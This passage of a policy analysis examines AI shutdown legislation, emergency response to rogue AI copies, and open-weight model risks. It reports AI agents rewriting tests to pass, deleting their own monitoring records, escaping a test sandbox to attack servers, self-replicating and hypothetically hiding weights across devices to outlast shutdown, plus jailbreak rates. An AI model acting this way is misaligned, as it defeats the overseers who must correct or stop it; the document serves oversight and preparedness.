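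California's legislature had been more specific in SB 1047, a bill it passed in 2024. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training and every copy and modified version the developer controlled, including any used only inside the company. SB 1047 gave no agency an emergency power to order a shutdown, so the state would have had to go to court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

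The federal bill would also require CISA to consider a graduated framework, in which the response depends on how severe and immediate the risk is. A company might slow the model's output, limit its users or chips, disable one capability, move services to a backup or an earlier version, suspend the system, or shut it down. If agents were attacking websites through a browsing tool, for example, the company could disable that tool and still let customers use the model to draft letters. CISA would only have to consider this framework, so its final rules might not include all of these steps.

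The bill does not require a company to show that its shutdown system works before an emergency. Officials would check only after issuing an order. CISA's standards on how to shut a system down would be voluntary and due 180 days after enactment, three months later than the binding rule. The bill also forgives violations that result from a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a minor fault, but read literally, it would also excuse a company whose shutdown system failed in an emergency, as long as the company repaired it within those 30 days.

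CISA could deal with much of this by requiring drills. TechRound describes a proposed British amendment on shutdown powers over data centres, which would require emergency exercises and technical systems that can carry out a government order. To avoid cutting off every customer during a drill, a company could stop the model in one region at a quiet hour, or practise on a model it is about to retire.

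Drills would also show whether fallback versions work. If a hospital has built its appointment system on a model, a sudden shutdown could leave patients without appointments, and the bill directs CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. An earlier version of the model would help only if the company still had enough chips to run it, the hospital's software worked with it, and it didn't have the same fault as the version it replaced.

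### What would count as an incident

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident. The first is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down. The second is behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The third is a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

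The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), Lieu describes a power to slow or stop a model that poses a catastrophic risk, but the bill does not allow an order on the basis of risk alone. Unintended behaviour is the only kind of covered incident that must cause harm to count. This low bar is justified because if the bill covered only disasters, every order would come too late to prevent one. The bill also covers a system that hides something from its monitor, which lets the government act on an early warning.

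The drawback is that ordinary misbehaviour could count too. A coding agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes is pursuing a goal nobody intended, and METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. If a company's agents carried out 10 million tasks a day and one in 100,000 involved such misbehaviour, the company would have to report 100 covered incidents a day. Any of them could give the Secretary grounds for an order, although the order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

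The bill does not specify how sure the Secretary must be that an incident has occurred. Requiring stronger evidence for more severe measures would reduce the risk of a mistaken shutdown. As a hypothetical example, suppose a danger, if real, would cause $1 billion in damage. Slowing the model down would cost its users $5 million and prevent half the damage, while a shutdown would cost $50 million and prevent all of it.

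If slowing the model down costs $5 million and would prevent $500 million of damage, it is worthwhile when the chance that the danger is real is above 1 per cent. A full shutdown costs another $45 million and would prevent another $500 million of damage, so it is worthwhile only when that chance is above 9 per cent. Officials would never have such exact figures, but Congress could apply the same reasoning by letting the Secretary restrict a system for a few days on credible evidence of danger and requiring a confirmed incident before a shutdown.

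### One incident, from report to appeal

Suppose a company earns $4 billion a year from a model that its customers use as an agent to maintain their software. On 1 March, engineers discover that some agents have been deleting records of their own actions from the monitoring system. The agents were doing real work for customers at the time, so this is a covered incident.

| Step | Time limit in the bill | In this example |
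|---|---|---|
| The company reports the incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it | By 16 March |
| The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, then issues an order | None | Noon on 18 March |
| The company stops the model, preserves its weights and records, notifies users and confirms that it has complied | As soon as practicable for the preservation, notices and confirmation; the order can set the time for stopping | Evening of 18 March |
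| The department verifies the shutdown | None | Late March |
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order | By noon on 20 March |
| The Secretary decides | Five days after the request; no answer counts as a refusal | By 25 March |
| The company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order | By 17 May |

Fifteen days is a long time to leave such agents running. The Secretary could act before the company reports, on a tip from a customer, but the company might be the only one that knew. The July text of the FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours, which would make this report due by 4 March. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill's sponsors cut the limit from the 15 days in their June draft.

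The company must preserve the weights so that investigators can work out why the agents deleted the records. But the company could also use the weights to restart the model, so the department would need to check that the model had stopped and stayed off. The bill allows the department to use audits, the system's own records, on-site inspections and other forensic methods.

Asking for reconsideration would not pause the order, which is sensible because a pause would give a dangerous system more time to do harm. But the company would have only 48 hours to object, and the bill does not require the Secretary to tell the company why the order was issued. The Secretary would have to explain the decision in a report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. The same official would issue and reconsider the order, so the first independent review would come from the Court of Appeals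 for the District of Columbia Circuit, which would also have no deadline under the bill.

The order would have no expiry date, and the bill does not say what a company must do before it can restart a system. A mistaken order could therefore last for months. Orders under the July FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 or 90 days, and a similar limit here would force the Secretary to review the evidence again. Congress could also require every order to include written reasons, with any secret evidence in an annex for company staff with security clearance. The British amendment would give data centre operators advance notice where possible and let them challenge a decision in the High Court.

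A company that lacked the required abilities or failed to report an incident could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that violated the emergency provisions could face up to $20 million a day. Both penalties require notice and an opportunity for a hearing. If the company in this example ignored the order for 60 days, it could owe $1.2 billion, nearly twice what the model would have earned in that time. But a model that brought in $10 billion a year would earn about $27 million a day, more than the maximum penalty. For the most successful products, the Attorney General's power to ask a federal court to enforce the order is probably the stronger threat.

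### Whether the July attack would have qualified

When Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, they said it addressed the problems behind both the attack on Hugging Face and the government's action against Anthropic in June. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), refers to future incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue", but the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack in July had not been deployed to customers.

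The attack also began in a test, and the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that this exclusion stopped applying when the agents left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not. OpenAI could reply that the bill does not define "other structured testing", and that the agents were still working on the test when they attacked. The government's reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the question should be settled before an emergency.

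The bill applies only to companies that offer the technology to third parties, but it does not make clear whether an order could also cover models that such a company does not offer. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, so an order could probably have covered that model's part in the attack. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, which would exclude the research model. On a broader reading, OpenAI qualifies because of its commercial products, and an order can then cover any of its systems above the computing threshold. A company that used its models only internally would fall outside the bill on either reading.

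Congress could fix both problems with short amendments. The testing exclusion could end as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment, and the emergency power could cover internal models that meet the computing threshold.

Even with those changes, an order would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's security monitoring raised its alarm on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and a report would not have been due until 3 August. OpenAI could have stopped its own test without an order if it had realised sooner that it should.

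Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wants policymakers to concentrate on mandatory monitoring for a related reason. Giella quotes him as saying that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". He is only partly right about the danger, because the July agents did take over computers. But he is right to call for mandatory monitoring, which the bill does not include even though its reporting period starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident.

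### Copies that an order cannot reach

A shutdown order is directed at a company, so it may not stop a stolen copy of the company's model. Suppose that before the order of 18 March, a thief had copied the model's weights and was running them on rented machines abroad. The company could stop every copy it ran, and inspectors could correctly confirm that it had complied, while the stolen copy kept running. The thief would not be a covered company. The department could investigate abroad where the law allowed, but the bill gives it no power to switch off someone else's machine there.

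A company may also be unable to shut down copies it has supplied to customers. Anthropic has told a court that it has no "kill switch" for the models it supplied to the Pentagon. The bill requires a company to be able to stop inference of its covered technology, which might mean Anthropic would have to build such a switch, but the text does not mention copies on customers' own computers. The Pentagon would presumably object to a remote switch that could disable a military system.

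DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the scheme would still depend on private companies' cooperation. Penalties can make a company with American offices and customers cooperate, but the company would have no control over a copy of its model that it does not run. An order to a data centre, as in the British proposal, could stop such a copy if officials knew which building it was in.

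The AI model itself might also interfere with a shutdown. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models could copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch, and reports that models have tried all three. Under the bill, interference with a shutdown is a covered incident, but that would only give the Secretary grounds to issue another order to the same company. A better protection is to build the shutdown system on equipment that the company's AI agents cannot access, and to have auditors verify this.

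### What happened when the government acted in June 2026

The US government has already caused two frontier models to go offline without using a law designed for that purpose. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive applied only to foreign nationals and did not order a general shutdown.

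Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing access for everyone. A developer that runs its own model and is willing to comply can therefore withdraw it quickly. The episode did not test what would happen if a company refused, or if the model was running somewhere the company could not control.

Since Anthropic could not check users' nationality, American customers lost access too. An order aimed at certain users can only be as precise as the company's ability to identify them. The Kill Switch Act's requirement to be able to suspend particular accounts would have helped only if Anthropic had already known who held them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says that developers and their customers now need to consider whether to check users' nationality. Checking nationality would allow narrower orders,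 but companies would have to collect sensitive information about many people who had done nothing wrong.

The directive also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, which could have kept some of its engineers from working on the problem. Customers could still switch to Anthropic's other models if their software worked with one. The episode added to foreign governments' worries about relying on American AI. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a Politico article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology.

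According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not give specific details of the national security concern, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also said that, in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass.

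Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. Lieu writes that the government had concluded the models' safeguards were not strong enough to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, which does not settle who was right. It might have corrected a mistake or been satisfied that the danger had passed. But a company that never sees the case against its model cannot easily point out errors in it. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, as long as a law set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

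Lieu calls the directive a "blunt trade instrument" and complains that officials had no defined risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and ordering a worldwide shutdown. His bill would give them more options, but probably not in a case like this one. Under the bill, a way around a model's safeguards counts as a covered incident only if something else also happens, such as the model hiding its actions or causing enough harm. The researchers' demonstration might also count as structured testing. Both models were new, so they had probably earned little or nothing in 2025. Officials with the same worry would probably have to use export controls again, which the bill would not prevent.

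## What can be done once copies run outside the developer's control

A shutdown order affects only the copies that a company runs. Responders can try to track down unauthorized copies one by one. Once a model's weights are published, tracking down every copy is not feasible, and most people who hold one have done nothing wrong. Containment then depends almost entirely on what the developer does before publication.

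### The last decision about an open-weight model

In mid-August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is unusually good at hacking. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), only trusted partners could use it at first. By the end of September anyone could download it.

Five months earlier, Anthropic had given a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. An Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), compared the two models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in this comparison, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times in 410 attempts to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a complete attack.

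A staged release gives defenders time to fix the flaws a model can find before attackers get it. Anthropic's partners had about five months before a comparable open model arrived, while Z.ai's had about six weeks. With open weights, staging helps little unless the developer has decided beforehand which findings would cancel publication. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about a month after the announcement. A regulator with power over Z.ai would have needed that result while only the partners had the model.

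Testers also have to examine a model without its safeguards if a determined user could remove them. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Even with the safeguards in place, Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models. Anthropic, which sells Claude as a closed model, benefits from this comparison.

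A test of an open-weight model should use a copy retrained to be dangerous, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss-120b. The developer should also leave a margin for error, because the software that people build around the weights keeps improving after release.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

Some researchers are trying to build protections that users cannot train away. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives these protections its lowest grade for readiness, reserved for ideas that lack even a working prototype. It gives the same grade to technology that would restrict models to particular chips, making stolen weights much less useful.

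In August 2025, a team that included researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and UK AISI had some success with a simpler method. They removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data so that the model never learned the material. Their 6.9-billion-weight model resisted retraining on up to 300 million word fragments of such text, but it could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt.

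Filtering training data suits knowledge that few legitimate users need. It would be much harder to use against replication, because replication relies on ordinary computer administration, and a model that had never learned that would be useless to programmers.

### The case for publishing anyway

An open-weight model cannot be recalled, which also protects the people who use it. Vonk, who often argues for running models on one's own machine, points out that nobody can take such a model away, raise its price or quietly change it. When Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June, a company running an open-weight model on its own computers would have kept access to its model.

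Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders benefit too. A small software firm that could not have joined Anthropic's programme can use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in its own code fairly cheaply and without showing the code to anyone.

Open models also still trail the best closed ones. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was behind those of the leading models. An attacker who can already use a better model gains little from GLM-5.3.

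The developer of a closed model can watch for attacks and close the attacker's account. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a free hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If the attacker ran that model on a private machine, no developer could have cut off the attacker's access.

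The argument for publication is strongest when a model is well behind the frontier and many other models can do the same things. It is much weaker for a model like GLM-5.3, which gave anyone with enough chips an ability that had been scarce.

### Chinese models inside American products

The account of the South Korean attacks comes from a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report is titled "Beijing's AI Playbook" and contains no allegation that the three companies it examined broke the law. The chairs worry mainly about dependence on China, but their findings also show how hard it is to trace a published model.

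Downloadable models have been compared to telephone network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to remove. That equipment stayed where it was installed, whereas a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, whose buyers may never learn where the model came from.

Spending records don't help much either. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Yet Airbnb's customised Qwen models handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months. If a cooperative company may need that long to remove a model it knows about, a general recall would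 almost certainly fail.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations. One is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. If someone discovered a dangerous flaw in a model from any country, owners could use the list to find their copies quickly. The list would not help with copies held by criminals. The chairs also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

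*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who called the investigation politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies. The claim about costs is plausible, since the committee chairs themselves found that US developers offered no alternative as cheap and flexible. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the investigators also examined whether American policy on open weights was adequate. The chairs propose a national effort to build American open-weight models, which would reduce dependence on China but add to the number of models that nobody can recall.

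### Hunting down unauthorised copies

As far as the public knows, nobody has yet had to remove large numbers of unauthorized AI agents from other people's computers. The steps would probably resemble those that security teams take against ordinary malware.

| Step | Who can act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the copies | Victims, cloud companies, the developer, security agencies | Agreed warning signs, and a duty to report them |
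| Identify the system | The developer, CAISI, UK AISI | A quick way to share samples with rival companies and other countries |
| Find the hardware | Cloud companies, internet providers, police | Fast legal access to records abroad |
| Cut off computing, accounts and payments | Cloud companies, banks, currency exchanges, websites | An authority that can get them all to act at once, and protection for honest mistakes |
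| Repair affected systems | The owners, with help from security agencies | Help for small owners, and a clear power to act when owners don't respond |
| Confirm removal | Nobody in particular | A standard of proof, and someone who can declare the incident over |

**Detection** is the weakest step. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These would help a company monitoring its own agents, but nobody is monitoring a stray copy. The first clue might be an unexplained cloud bill or a hacked server whose chips run constantly. Victims often miss such clues, as did two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into during testing.

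*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, found that detection still relied on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking. It also found no consensus on which warning signs matter most.

**Identifying the system** means working out whether an AI agent is responsible and, if so, which model it runs on. If responders recover a weights file, they can compare it with the developer's original. Confirming an exact match takes minutes. If someone has retrained the model, the weights will differ, but a careful comparison will usually still show the resemblance. Without the file, responders have to rely on the agent's behaviour and writing, which are much weaker evidence. Identifying the model lets responders determine how many chips each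 copy needs and whether the developer has a leak that could produce more copies.

Attribution also affects diplomacy. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. Whom the United States blamed affected how other countries were likely to respond. An attack by rogue agents could easily look like the work of a foreign state, and a government that publicly blamed the wrong country would lose the cooperation it needed to find the machines running the agents there.

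**Finding the hardware** usually starts with an internet address. If the copies run in a few data centres, police can trace the addresses to a cloud company and then to a customer. Barnett and colleagues warn that if the copies have spread to personal computers or a network of hacked devices, tracing them could be effectively impossible. They want governments to track shipments of AI chips, which is not technically difficult. Investigators would then know where a large model could be running, but not what any particular chip was doing. Tracking chip shipments would also miss the cheap television boxes on which Anthropic's researchers ran a smaller model.

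### What cloud companies can do

Cloud companies matter more than anyone else here, because they can switch off a machine without finding whoever is using it. They know who pays for each machine, how much data it sends and how many chips the customer rents. They usually know much less about what the customer is running, and many customers chose them partly for that privacy.

Microsoft proposes identity checks for customers who obtain frontier-scale computing power, but these could miss a copy that needs only one chip. They would also miss a copy running in a hacked account, because the account's real owner has already passed the check. Microsoft therefore also wants providers to watch for signs that someone has taken over an account.

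Responders would want to cut off every known copy at the same time, because closing accounts one by one would give the remaining copies warning and time to move. They would also want cloud companies to save the contents of each machine's memory first, since it might contain messages to copies that nobody has found. The agent could keep doing damage while the memory was being saved. A cloud company may act too late if it waits for a court order, but acting on a phone call could mean shutting down a hospital whose account the agent had hijacked. A law could settle this in advance by naming an agency that can request a shutdown, setting a time limit and protecting companies that comply in good faith.

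Another option is to block the copies' payments, since agents that rent computers have to pay for them. Banks and currency exchanges can freeze accounts, but they cannot freeze cryptocurrency that an agent holds directly. Someone could also deliberately give an agent cryptocurrency and run it on spare computers that strangers rent out through a marketplace, so that no single company could close its account. Barnett and colleagues suggest requiring identity checks, or proof that the customer is human, for cloud services, online finance and freelance work websites. These checks would slow an agent down, but they would also somewhat reduce everyone else's privacy.

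Microsoft would also give every authorised agent its own identity and an accountable owner, so an agent with neither would stand out, at least on services that check. For systems with serious consequences, it proposes a "safety brake", a tested control outside the model that can pause, isolate or end its activity. A copy on a thief's computer would have no such brake, so the measure protects mainly against agents that misbehave on a company's own machines.

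### Repairing machines and proving that the copies are gone

After deleting an agent from a hacked server, the owner also has to fix the flaw that let it in, change the passwords and keys it might have accessed, and preferably rebuild the machine from a clean backup.

Some owners will never respond, but American courts have let the FBI clean up private machines without asking their owners. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had deleted a Chinese spying program called PlugX from about 4,200 computers in the United States. The operation worked because French investigators had found a built-in command that made the program delete itself. A misbehaving AI agent would probably have no such command, and an American warrant would not cover machines abroad.

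Responders can confirm only with some degree of confidence that no copies remain. Suppose a surviving copy has a 5 per cent chance of revealing its presence on any given day. The chance that it would stay hidden for 60 days is then about 5 per cent (0.95⁶⁰). But a copy that isn't running would not reveal its presence, so 60 days without a detection would not show that it was gone.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes how a capable agent might wait out restrictions. The agent could split its weights among many household devices and leave behind a small program that monitors the news for signs that officials are lifting the restrictions. When it found such signs, the program would reassemble the weights and restart the agent. The agent would need access to a great many devices and the foresight to prepare before anyone acted. No published test has shown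 a model doing anything like this, but responders could reasonably keep some restrictions in place after the last known copy is gone.

### An illustration of how fast responders must work

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the number of copies grows by a share *g* each day, and responders then remove a share *m* of the total. At the end of each day, the number of copies is (1 + *g*)(1 − *m*) times what it was the day before, so it falls only if *m* is greater than *g*/(1 + *g*). If copies grow by 10 per cent a day, responders have to remove more than 0.10/1.10, or about 9.1 per cent, of them each day to reduce the number.

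If ten copies run unnoticed for 30 days, they become about 174. If responders then remove 20 per cent a day, the total falls by 12 per cent a day because the remaining copies keep replicating, and it takes about 40 days to drop below one. If they had started on day 5, with 16 copies, they would have needed about 22 days. Removing only 10 per cent a day would also be enough in theory, but clearing the 174 copies would take about 17 months.

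Responders might be able to remove only a fixed number of copies each day, however many there are. A team that can remove 20 a day makes progress only if there are fewer than 200, because 200 copies gain another 20 each day. It could clear the 174 copies in about 22 days. If it started two days later, with 211 copies, the number would keep growing despite the removals.

Copies could spread quickly. In Palisade's experiment, one model spread from Canada to machines in three other countries in under three hours, though the machines were easy targets. If copies doubled every day, responders would have to remove more than half of them daily to reduce their number.

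The calculation leaves out several factors. Growth would slow as the copies ran out of suitable machines, but could speed up if they found a flaw in a widely used program. Responders would probably catch the most careless copies first, so the share they removed would fall over time. Copies might also hide or stop running once removals began. Even with an average below one, some copies could survive, and a single survivor could start the process again. Some measures, such as more careful customer checks by cloud companies, would make it both harder for copies to spread and easier for responders to trace them.

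### Three emergency plans compared

Planning for copies that run outside the developer's control is recent. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) included loss of control among three scenarios in a paper on federal preparedness for AI emergencies, and borrowed ideas from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. Three later plans go further, and differ mainly in which part of an emergency they cover.

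In their July 2025 report, Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write and rehearse rules for escalating a problem, and that governments consider mandatory incident reports, protect whistleblowers and keep track of computing resources. The report is most useful on the period before an escape. For the period afterwards, it mostly recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible measures and that researchers find better ones. Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

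China already has an emergency system to build on. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in November 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*) explains that Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery, and that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Guidance from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, adds ten types of incident and four levels of severity.

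Zhang and colleagues focus on prevention and early warning, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to precautions. The TC260 guidance covers response and recovery, but it is written for companies that provide AI services, and no such company operates a copy that is running outside the developer's control.

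Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework starts roughly where the other two stop. It separates containment, which stops an incident from growing, from neutralisation, which removes the threat so that officials can safely lift restrictions. It also separates accidents from deliberate resistance. If several AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, an automatic circuit breaker can disconnect them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If an AI system is actively working against its operators, officials have to tighten restrictions step by step and keep each one until they have verified that it worked.

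The framework has three classes of severity. In class 0, the response requires no restrictions on important infrastructure and affects at most one data centre. Class 1 allows officials to shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network. Class 2 means widespread emergency shutdowns of infrastructure such as electricity, which Gruetzemacher accepts would be catastrophic in themselves.

An official might learn on day 30 that the 174 copies are running in 40 data centres in a dozen countries. The official could learn from the RAND report which organisations should be talking to one another. An official in China would also have a legal system for declaring an emergency and mobilising people, at least for the copies within the country. Gruetzemacher's classes would help the official avoid overreacting, but this case falls between two of them. It involves far more than one data centre,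 yet closing 174 accounts is much less drastic than shutting down part of a network. An outbreak of this size is probably among the more likely ones, so the framework would benefit from a class for it.

None of the three plans solves how to act across borders. Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves out detection, verification and geopolitics. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that officials lack a shared working definition of loss of control, so the countries involved might not agree on what they were dealing with. Microsoft proposes that governments agree on common categories for incidents, name a contact in each country, set up secure channels and hold joint exercises. Countries could take these modest steps without agreeing on anything else about AI. The planned hotline between the United States and China could be one of the channels, but only if the people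 at each end had the authority to get a machine switched off.

### Shutting down the internet, and other last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three measures that the United States might take quickly, alone and with worldwide effect. It assumes that an AI system has spread or will soon spread around the world, and that officials have concluded it is an imminent, catastrophic threat. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better when officials know where the system is.

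The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, a little more than the area of Portugal. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, so the chips in a data centre might survive while the electricity grid failed. The explosions would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

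Shutting down the internet sounds easier, but engineers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Disable the address book.** The domain name system turns names such as a company's web address into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would work for about another day. An AI system could also use the numbers directly.
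- **Withdraw the routes.** The largest networks tell one another how to reach each part of the internet. If they all stopped at once, most of it would become unreachable. Many of these networks are outside the United States, and a capable system might set up other routes through machines it controls.
- **Disconnect the cables.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some important cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Vermeer judges a complete disconnection physically impossible in the time available.

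Any of these measures would at best stop the AI system from spreading and coordinating. The copies would still exist, and people would have to track them down without the internet, while hospitals, banks, power companies and emergency services struggled with the same outage.

The third measure is to use other software against the rogue system. One proposal is "digital vermin", simple programs that would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. Another is a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete it. Vermeer considers such tools relatively more likely to work than the other two measures, partly because a hunter/killer could run on whole data centres while its target had to steal computing power. But nobody has built a hunter/killer for this purpose, and to compete with an unconstrained system, it might need so much freedom that people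 could lose control of it too.

Vox quotes Vermeer's complaint that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" for responding to a rogue AI. Vermeer's study concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, and that countries that planned together beforehand could use faster, more local and less damaging measures. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the study before publication, adds that officials will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know people can survive it. That means securing supplies of food and medicine, adding spare grid capacity and giving people a way to shut down power equipment by hand. Most of these preparations would also help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so a government could justify paying for them even if it thought a rogue AI very unlikely.

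## Objections to mandatory audits and shutdown powers

Mandatory audits and shutdown powers are more controversial than spare grid capacity or medicine stockpiles, which few people oppose. They cost particular companies money and give officials power over those companies. Some critics think these measures go much too far, while others think they legitimize building systems that nobody should build.

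### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, a former Trump administration AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself. He argues that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). A company that sells one family of models would pay for one set of checks, while businesses that build many small custom models might pay for each one. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification would require, while startups would have to hire them.

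Whether he is right depends on which companies a law covers. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, Sacks wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected that the bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. Leading models are trained with about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

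A rough calculation supports him on this point. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, which many startups could raise. At the same prices, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million and 10²⁷ about $1.4 billion.

Other audit rules have higher thresholds. Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly independent audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, as the law firm Akerman explains. According to the software vendor Airia, the revenue threshold is $500 million and the starting date is 1 January 2027. The table compares three thresholds, using the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues give as the minimum cost of a moderately thorough audit.

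| Rule | Smallest company that would need an audit | What $1 million would mean to it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | $500 million in revenue, and a model above a computing threshold | 0.2% of revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | $50 million in revenue, and $1 billion of AI spending over three years | 2% of revenue, or 0.3% of a year's AI spending |
| A 10²⁵ threshold with no revenue test | A startup with, for example, $5 million in revenue | 20% of revenue |

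Sacks's charge therefore applies to a rule based only on a low computing threshold, but not to the Illinois law or the July FRONTIER Act, which would cover a handful of companies. Ordinary business regulation can cover tens of thousands. AEI describes an official estimate that a privacy risk assessment in California would take each firm 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or about $6,800. If all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to do one, the total cost in the first year would be about $354 million.

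Running a regulator also costs money. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed state commission on frontier AI would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, with most of the money coming from fees, assessments and penalties. Five large developers could easily split $30 million, but a smaller one that crossed the threshold would struggle to pay an equal share. Fees should therefore rise with revenue.

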